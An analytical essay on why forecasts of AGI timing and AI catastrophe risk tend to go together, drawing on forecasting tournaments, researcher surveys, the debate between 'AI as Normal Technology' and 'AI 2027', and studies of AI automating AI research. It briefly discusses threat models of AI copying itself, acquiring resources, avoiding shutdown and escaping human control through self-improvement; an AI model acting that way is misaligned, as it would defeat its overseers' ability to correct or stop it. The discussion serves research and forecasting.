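These thousand-year forecasts deserve limited weight. Most research on the accuracy of human forecasters covers questions that take two years or less to settle, and many participants in both groups said they weren't confident about events so far away. But the answers do show that the skeptics didn't believe advanced AI would be safe forever.

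### What news would bring them together?

If the two sides disagreed about risk because they disagreed about the pace of progress, news about progress should bring them closer. The organizers tested this by looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. All but one of these questions would have an answer by the end of 2030.

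The best question for closing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The calculation for one pair, a skeptic with the pseudonym Blake and a worried participant called Yael, shows how much the answer would matter.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
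| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To estimate how far apart the pair will be in 2030, the organizers needed a single probability for the finding. They converted each person's probability into odds and took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product:

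Blake's odds = 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176

Yael's odds = 0.315 / 0.685 = 0.460

Combined odds = √(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285

Combined probability = 0.285 / 1.285 ≈ 22%

The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly lower figure, 21.5 points. With either figure, the answer to the best question they found would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

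The table also shows that Blake and Yael would disagree more if METR found the dangerous abilities, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. If METR found nothing, they would move closer, because Yael would become a little less worried.

News about AI's general abilities did even less to narrow the disagreement. Answering a question about either AI solving new mathematical problems or AI writing code would, in expectation, push the typical pair slightly further apart. This helps explain why a run of impressive results doesn't settle the argument, since a skeptic can be surprised by the results and still see no reason why the AI would kill anyone.

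The most relevant question for impact timelines was whether the world economy would enter a period of transformative growth by 2070. Learning the answer would increase the typical pair's disagreement about risk by about 5%. The reason is unclear, but worried participants may have thought that an AI catastrophe could prevent the growth, so a lack of growth wouldn't fully reassure them. Still, if the dispute about risk were mainly about when AI will transform the economy, learning the answer should have greatly reduced the disagreement.

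Some participants did associate shorter timelines with higher risk. Xander, a worried participant, started with a risk estimate of 35% and added 10 percentage points for the shorter timelines that METR's finding would imply.

### Shorter timelines without more fear

Surveys of AI researchers cover many more people, who aren't chosen for their views on risk. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. It received replies from 2,778 people, about 15% of those it reached, though most questions went to only some of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction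 or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

These figures describe the group as a whole, so they don't show whether the researchers who expected AI soonest were also the most afraid. But AI Impacts had run a similar survey the year before, and comparing the two is informative.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines better than people at every task (50% chance by) | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or similar | 5% | 5% |
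| Median chance that loss of control of AI causes extinction or similar | 10% | 10% |
| Mean chance that the long-run effect is extremely bad | 14% | 9% |

The forecast date moved 13 years closer in a single year, but respondents' risk estimates didn't rise. They would have risen by about 13 percentage points if respondents had accepted McAleese's guess that each extra year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one point.

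Researchers may still think timing matters. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, but so did widely publicized letters about AI's dangers, and governments began to discuss regulation. Good news about the world's response could have offset bad news about speed. Something similar happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate a few months earlier, where six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

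The 2023 survey also gives some idea of how much the time horizon matters. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents how likely extinction was at any time and another how likely it was within the next 100 years. The median estimate was 5% in both groups, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. So the typical AI researcher who worries about extinction seems to worry about it happening this century or early in the next. The skeptics in the debate, by contrast, gave estimates that depended greatly on how far ahead they looked.

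Heninger spot-checked individual answers and found no apparent link between early dates and high risk estimates, which is the most direct evidence against the pattern. But wording affects answers to such surveys so much that it could easily hide a real correlation.

Survey answers about timelines depend on how the question is asked. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the date with a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. Even for tasks, people who were given probabilities and asked for years reached 50% after 17 years, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities reached it after 34. The risk answers are also inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is a special case of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely, but its median was twice as high because different people answered the two questions.

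Noise like this weakens any correlation. Statisticians describe an answer's reliability as the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people, and not wording or chance. The correlation in a survey is then roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of dates × reliability of risks)

If the true correlation were 0.5 and both sets of answers had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation in the survey would be only 0.25, which is easy to miss in a quick look at a scatterplot. These inputs are invented because nobody knows how reliable such answers are.

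### Tools and agents

Field's early 2025 survey of 111 experts is smaller but better suited to finding worldviews, because Field asked everyone about the same beliefs. Field calls the two clusters of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

Field didn't ask when the experts expected AGI. The closest thing to a forecast was the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% agreed with. Agreement was strongly correlated with other beliefs in the survey. But the statement is about both when AGI will arrive and whether to worry about it, so some of its correlation with beliefs about risk comes from the wording. An expert who thinks AGI is 80 years away and terrifying would reject it, and so would one who expects harmless AGI next year.

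The differences between professions are more informative. This table gives the average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

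Safety researchers were the most confident in deep learning and the most worried about its consequences. Academics and industry professionals doubted the method and, on average, leaned slightly toward thinking that people exaggerate the danger. This pattern is consistent with deep-learning skepticism and low risk estimates going together, but the sample included at most about ten safety researchers. Only 111 of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI safety or unusually annoyed by it.

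### How a worldview could do it

None of these studies shows that a worldview causes the pattern. But a small calculation can show how a worldview could cause it, even if the date AGI arrives has no effect on how dangerous AGI is.

Suppose a forecaster is unsure which of two worldviews is correct. In the normal-technology worldview, people can keep AI under control and progress depends on slow institutions. In the superintelligence worldview, AI can improve very quickly until it far surpasses people, who then struggle to control it. The numbers below are invented.

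| | Normal technology | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster's confidence in the worldview | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that AGI arrives early (before 2035, say) if it's correct | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it's correct, whatever the date | 2% | 25% |

Before any news, her catastrophe probability is the average of the two risks, weighted by her confidence in each worldview:

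0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 25% = 8.9%

The overall chance of an early arrival is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 7% + 18% = 25%

Now suppose AGI does arrive early. Of the 25% chance that this would happen, 18 points came from the superintelligence worldview, so her confidence in that worldview should rise to 18 / 25, or 72%. The normal-technology worldview falls to 28%. Her new estimate of the risk is

0.28 × 2% + 0.72 × 25% = 18.6%

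If AGI doesn't arrive early, her confidence should move the other way. The chance of a late arrival was 75%, of which 63 points (70% × 90%) came from the normal-technology worldview and 12 (30% × 40%) from the other. These become 84% and 16%, and the risk is

0.84 × 2% + 0.16 × 25% = 5.7%

Early arrival therefore goes with more than three times the risk of late arrival, even though the risk within each worldview is the same for both. The date matters only because it is evidence about which worldview is correct.

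Delay may also reduce risk directly, by giving people time to prepare. If late arrival halved the risk under both worldviews, the figure for late arrival would fall to 2.8%, and the 18.6% for early arrival would be more than six times as high. A survey that compared only these two figures couldn't separate the effect of worldview from the effect of the extra time.

So far the model describes one forecaster who changes her mind. It also explains why long timelines and low risk estimates could go together across different people, if they all accept the middle and bottom rows of the table but differ in their confidence in the superintelligence worldview.

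| Confidence in superintelligence worldview | Chance of early AGI | Catastrophe probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 15% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 25% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 35% | 13.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 20.4% |

Every 10 points of confidence adds 5 points to the chance of early AGI and 2.3 points to the risk, so the two forecasts would be perfectly correlated. Real people also disagree about what each worldview implies, which would weaken the correlation. Someone like Byrnes, who expects AGI to need a new method but thinks the result will be extremely dangerous, wouldn't fit this pattern.

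The link in this calculation depends on the assumption that the superintelligence worldview makes both early AGI and catastrophe more likely. If early AGI had a 30% chance under both worldviews, its arrival would not be evidence for either, and the forecaster's risk estimate would stay at 8.9%.

### Other ways to get the same correlation

Fear of AI and short timelines may go together because of the community people join, even if no single set of premises implies both. People who fear AI may go to work on AI safety, where they meet colleagues who expect AGI soon. People who join because they expect AGI soon may learn to fear it there.

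Field's survey allows a rough test of how much one small community could contribute. Suppose that among academics and engineers there were no link between thinking AGI too far away to worry about and thinking the risks overstated. The safety researchers, who rejected both statements, would still create a correlation in the whole sample of about

0.093 × 0.907 × 1.2 × 1.7 / (1.31 × 1.19) ≈ 0.11

The first two numbers are the shares of safety researchers and everyone else. The next two are the differences between the two groups' average answers to the two statements, and the numbers in brackets are the standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers were. A correlation of 0.11 is small. If the true link is as strong as Field suggests, a handful of safety researchers can't account for all of it, so it must also exist among people outside their community.

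Skeptics might worry more about AI if they were more familiar with the arguments for worrying. Grace and colleagues noticed that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates of it. In Field's survey, 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

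But familiarity explains little of the variation between individuals. Knowing about instrumental convergence has a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

Experiments are better evidence, because they can change what people know. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short readings, including a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment and, as a control, a news article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but the differences could have been due to chance. Five minutes of reading is also a very weak test of whether information can change a belief that someone may have held for years.

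The 2023 debate was a much stronger one. The skeptics read a long series of essays on AI risk, questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group. By the end, each side could summarize the other's best arguments well, but the skeptics' median risk estimate had only risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from the institute's earlier tournament. Specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much.

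Unfamiliarity may still explain why some academics dismiss a risk they have hardly heard of, but it can't explain the views of the skeptics in the debate, who knew the arguments. Neither side of the earlier tournament was much better informed about the near future, either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

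**General pessimism, or habits with numbers.** In that tournament, the specialists gave higher chances than the superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, though the difference was largest for AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The superforecasters also expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, five years later than the experts did. AI's results on research-level mathematics in 2026 make both dates look much too late. Later dates and lower risk estimates therefore went together in the tournament too, but the two groups also differed more broadly in how they think about disasters.

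Part of that difference may reflect how people use small probabilities more than what they believe. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The graduates' estimates were almost a million times lower when the researchers first gave them examples of very unlikely events and their odds. People who rarely work with tiny probabilities may write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", where a superforecaster would write "0.1%". This could make the skeptics and the worried group seem further apart than they are, but it can hardly explain why they also disagree about dates.

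### What would separate the explanations?

Asking people how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived early, and how dangerous if it arrived late, doesn't show whether they think timing itself affects the risk. In the calculation with the two worldviews, a forecaster who thinks timing has no effect would still answer 18.6% for early arrival and 5.7% for late arrival, because she would treat the date as evidence about which worldview is right.

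A better question would change the date of AGI without giving her evidence about worldviews. Suppose she learns that a treaty will delay AGI until after 2035, whichever worldview is correct. The table uses the same invented inputs as before.

| What the forecaster learns | Her estimate if timing has no effect | Her estimate if late arrival halves the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 8.9% | 6.8% |
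| AGI will arrive late | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| A treaty will make AGI arrive late | 8.9% | 4.5% |

The treaty lowers her risk estimate if delay makes AI safer, and leaves it unchanged if timing has no effect. The difference between her answers to the second and third rows shows how much of the link between long timelines and low risk estimates comes from her worldview.

Researchers have already asked a few questions roughly like this. In the 2023 debate, the median skeptic thought an enforced international pause of at least six months would lower the risk from 0.10% to 0.09%. If investment in AI fell by at least three quarters from its 2021 level, the skeptics' median would drop to 0.05%. That larger drop may only partly reflect a belief that slower is safer, because a collapse in investment would probably mean that AI had disappointed everyone, which would also be evidence about worldviews. A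 pause would be a cleaner test, but six months is very short, and an enforced agreement would also be a sign that governments can cooperate.

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 38% preferred faster, and 27% chose the current speed. Optimism depends on AI's benefits as well as its dangers, so someone could choose faster progress because it might cure diseases sooner. Even so, AI researchers don't all agree that slower progress would be better for humanity.

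The other explanations need different data.

| Explanation | What researchers could do | What they would find if it's right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared worldview | Measure premises such as "AI can far surpass people who use AI" separately from dates and risks | Among people with the same premises, dates and risks are unrelated |
| Community | Survey students before and after they join a laboratory or safety group | Both forecasts move toward those of new colleagues, without new arguments |
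| Familiarity | Randomly assign people to a long course on AI risk | The course raises risk estimates and lasts well beyond the final class |
| General pessimism or habits with numbers | Ask the same people about asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war | Those who rate AI risk low rate the others low too, and the link with dates shrinks once researchers allow for this |

Following the same people for several years would be especially useful, because their timelines and risk estimates would change at different times. If a researcher shortens her timeline after a new model comes out but becomes more worried only after she changes jobs, her colleagues probably influenced her worry more than her premises did. A single survey can't distinguish these influences, since it records both beliefs at once.

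Some of the analysis could be done with existing data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of data and code from the 2023 debate, contains each participant's conditional forecasts on the cruxes under a pseudonym. Anyone could check whether, among the skeptics alone, those who thought transformative growth by 2070 was more likely also gave AI a higher chance of causing a catastrophe. With only 11 people on each side, though, the correlation would have to be about 0.6 or higher to be unlikely to arise by chance.

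## What would its holders accept as evidence against them?

The participants in the 2023 debate had to say what news would change their forecasts. Deep-learning skeptics would give quite different answers from Narayanan and Kapoor.

New capabilities can prove a deep-learning skeptic wrong. Marcus thinks pure language models won't reach AGI, so one that did would refute him. His bet with Miles Brundage makes his broader doubts easier to check, because they agreed on ten difficult tasks in advance. Chollet has already responded to new capabilities by roughly halving his timeline.

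A skeptic of deep learning can still dispute why an AI system succeeded. If a system reached AGI in 2028, Marcus could credit the conventional software around the model. He might be right, but anyone who had relied on his argument to predict that AGI would come late would have been wrong about the date.

### A breakthrough that doesn't count

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about AI's impact, so a laboratory breakthrough doesn't refute it. In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they reduced their thesis to the causal claim that a capability affects society only through a long series of steps, and that people can intervene at many of them. They think anyone who accepts this shares their view, whatever effects that person expects AI to have. They call the claim very weak and say many readers find it "almost tautological".

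That makes it sound untestable, since a tautology stays true whatever happens. The AI Futures Project complained that it couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any date. The two had compared the future of AI to the gap between industrialization and electrification, so the group guessed they had 50 to 100 years in mind. It couldn't rule out 25 or 200.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025. They think detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only within the other worldview. They also say people's choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, so their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction".

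The best reason to call the normal-technology view untestable is that it is a prescription as well as a prediction. If AI transformed the world within five years, its holders could say that people had chosen badly and keep the prescription. Their prediction would still be wrong, because they have said that the change will take decades.

Some of their predictions could also fail much sooner, including those about forecasting and persuasion and one about programmers. In their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, quoted by the software writer Simon Willison, they say there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some level of capability.

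Programmers took up AI agents early and face few regulations, so Narayanan calls their profession a good leading indicator. If companies laid off most of their programmers because agents could do the whole job, that would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view, and it would probably come years before similar layoffs in hospitals. But people would argue about what caused the layoffs. In every case of AI layoffs that Narayanan and Kapoor examined, the company was under financial pressure, and they think it used AI as a convenient excuse.

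Others who hold the view watch the markets. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that those who think AI is a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect utopia or disaster listen to people who work in the industry. Prices are worth taking seriously because investors lose money when they're wrong, but investors can't easily price in something a laboratory keeps secret.

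### What both sides expect before 2029

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

They agreed that "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029. They defined it as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including all three versions of ARC-AGI, which doesn't seem too bold given GPT-6 Astra's scores. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected that in early 2029 people would be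 doing most jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently.

Their disagreements are mostly about what comes later.

| Question | *AI 2027* group | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Individual medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, because it needs long feedback from the real world |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence about automating AI research | Little about jobs; people will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
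| When will AI do simple errands reliably? | Probably within 10 years | Probably much later |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Capabilities increase very rapidly | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, could slow progress |
| Can people control AI without alignment? | Only while it is fairly weak | Yes, though alignment helps |

The statement also contains the clearest answer to the charge that the view can't be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. This is a real test, but the result might come too late for anyone to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would recognize AGI when it was first built, which leaves room to argue about the result.

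Since both sides expect much the same until 2029, a few quiet years shouldn't change many minds. Suppose a reader gives each worldview a 50% chance. She thinks the chance of strong AGI by the end of 2028 is 1% if the normal-technology view is right and 20% if the other side is right. If it doesn't arrive by then, her confidence in the normal-technology view becomes

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 55%

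If it does arrive, her confidence falls to about 5%. On these invented numbers, confidence in the view could fall quickly but rise only slowly, so its supporters shouldn't treat an ordinary 2027 as strong evidence for it.

Both sides already support many of the same policies. They want developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to have their own experts. Both also think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.

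Both sides also think rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, and they want the public to learn quickly about capabilities and safety incidents. Without that information, outsiders would have no good way to tell which side was right.

### AI that builds its successor

Recursive self-improvement could test these views earlier than strong AGI would, and it could count against both long timelines and low risk estimates. If AI systems improved themselves fast enough, the result might be a system that could remove the obstacles to its own use and escape human control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

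In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected the loop to begin within 2 to 10 years. Its case depends on the laboratories, where the usual causes of delay are weaker. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two of these causes: developers can't learn from a product's failures until it fails in real conditions, and people may not want to be guinea pigs. When the product is a research assistant used by its own developers, they can find failures the same day, and they have volunteered to test it.

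Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this would produce superintelligence, because of limits outside the AI system. In his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan gave the example of medical treatments. Clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, however quickly someone designs the drug.

He also said that people in AI tend to treat four separate things as one: self-improvement, humanlike intelligence, the transformation of the economy, and superintelligence. He compared them to the islands of Hawaii, which a ship's crew can call by one name from far away but needs to tell apart as the ship gets closer.

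Even "self-improvement" can mean very different things. In a weak version, a language model suggests many small changes to its own design, and a computer tests them and keeps the ones that work. In a strong version, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan thinks the weak version could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, since a computer can measure speed and efficiency. He doubts it would make AI creative, because nobody has a clear test for creativity.

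In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved self-improvement. Narayanan made the same exception in his keynote, where he defended the framework as applying "unless and until" there was a discontinuity.

But later in the same talk he said there was "no world" in which something a company did in a laboratory would put everyone out of work. His earlier statement left open a possibility that this one seems to rule out. He may mean that the weak version wouldn't matter much but the strong version might, which would be reasonable.

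In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to play a gradually larger part in AI research, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect such a moment either, but it expects progress to follow a smooth curve that becomes extremely steep. If progress sped up enormously without a discontinuity, both sides could say that events had matched their forecasts. A useful test therefore has to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

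Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research would speed up progress proportionally, because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas were less likely to catch on in fields that published more papers. A million artificial researchers might therefore write many more papers about transformers without speeding up progress to match.

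### How strong is the loop?

Anthropic and OpenAI report rapid progress in automating their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said that month that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

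Both claims come from the companies' own measurements. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, with people supervising. At OpenAI, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security. Some insiders expect much more soon. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, says in *Automating AI Research* that he has reluctantly come to believe that AI will do AI research from start to finish.

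Claude's share of the work doesn't reveal how much faster the work goes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The loop accelerates if

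a + b × c > 1

Here a is the effect of existing algorithms on the pace of further improvement, leaving aside any help from AI. It is usually well below 1 in established industries because ideas become harder to find. The term b is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities, and c is the effect of those capabilities on the pace of improvement.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.5 and c is 0.6. The total is 0.9, so AI keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises. A fairly small change in how much AI helps researchers can therefore determine whether the growth rate falls or rises.

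Cunningham and colleagues applied the model to real data by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimate that the loop will sustain itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been about 9% since coding agents came out. Over ten points, 9% gains would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times for 15% gains.

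The estimate is a rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers. It suggests that AI's growth isn't yet self-sustaining, but the figure seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They want companies to publish better data, including how quickly their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

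Crossing the 15% threshold wouldn't prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. AI might become very good at optimizing AI systems without improving much at broader economic tasks, which is close to what Narayanan predicts. The loop could also weaken again if researchers ran short of data, computing power for experiments, or people with good judgment about which experiments to run.

The time each cycle takes matters too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can head toward infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed to go around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total time for endlessly many generations is

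12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

This can't happen if each generation takes at least a month, for instance because training a model takes that long. But AI could still improve faster than exponentially if each generation brought a bigger gain than the last, so a minimum training time is only modestly reassuring.

### Can agents do the research?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested agents on the parts of research that a computer can't easily score. They gave agents the main questions from two papers that experts had submitted to a leading AI conference but hadn't yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

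For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for model usage, and computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The two agents began with ideas similar to the experts' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Although AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the experts later found, the agents mostly added caveats when they should have rethought the study. Both left more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

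The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical problems they met, although 9 of 11 colleagues had predicted before the test that they would get stuck on errors. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed as a researcher in nearly all the same ways. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes similar trouble with an earlier system, which failed in three of four attempts to produce a research paper.

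Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers weren't independent. They knew that AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they co-wrote the study. Kapoor and Narayanan also have a well-known position to defend, as they acknowledge. Still, their team published the reviews, and the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance either. Newer models have come out since, so the results may already understate what the best agents can do.

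Kirgis and colleagues themselves raise a more basic doubt. They don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research, and how much comes from steadily improving a measurable score. If improving scores is enough, an agent that can't write a decent conference paper might still build a better successor. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't mention this in its 81-page technical description of GPT-5.6 Sol.

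Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that improving scores would lead to explosive progress. Writing about the study in AI as Normal Technology, they appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The table shows the result when AI makes its part of the work 100 times as fast.

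| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of the whole process |
| --- | --- |
| One third | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that speeding up parts of AI research even a hundredfold achieves little if large bottlenecks remain. But their argument is much weaker if only 1% of the work can't be sped up. Its strength depends on how much of the research still needs human judgment, slow experiments or data from the outside world, and they say they don't yet know which bottlenecks will last.

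### Measuring long, messy work

Narayanan and Kapoor plan to repeat this kind of test regularly with more papers and newer models, and would like people who disagree with them to join the core team. They also helped launch CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy tasks, in April 2026. In one test, agents had to build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store.

Narayanan said in his keynote that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without a person in charge. An agent that reliably had all three would remove one of his main reasons for thinking that AI works better as a collaborator than as a replacement for workers.

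They want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which began as a better way to run benchmarks on agents, into an early warning system that reports when agents have crossed the thresholds needed for transformative effects in a particular field. They don't think crossing these thresholds would always be enough to produce those effects, but they say it would put much more strain on their claims about barriers outside the technology.

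This would be a better test than waiting for strong AGI because it could separate two explanations that are hard to tell apart today. Law firms might be changing slowly because institutions adapt slowly, or because AI still can't do enough of the work. If agents passed a demanding threshold for legal work and firms hardly changed over the next ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good evidence that the institutional barriers are real. If most firms reorganized within two years, the main barrier would have been the technology.

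The result would be more convincing if both sides agreed on the thresholds before anyone saw the scores. In their joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group said they were already working together on measures to distinguish the two futures they predict before either arrives.
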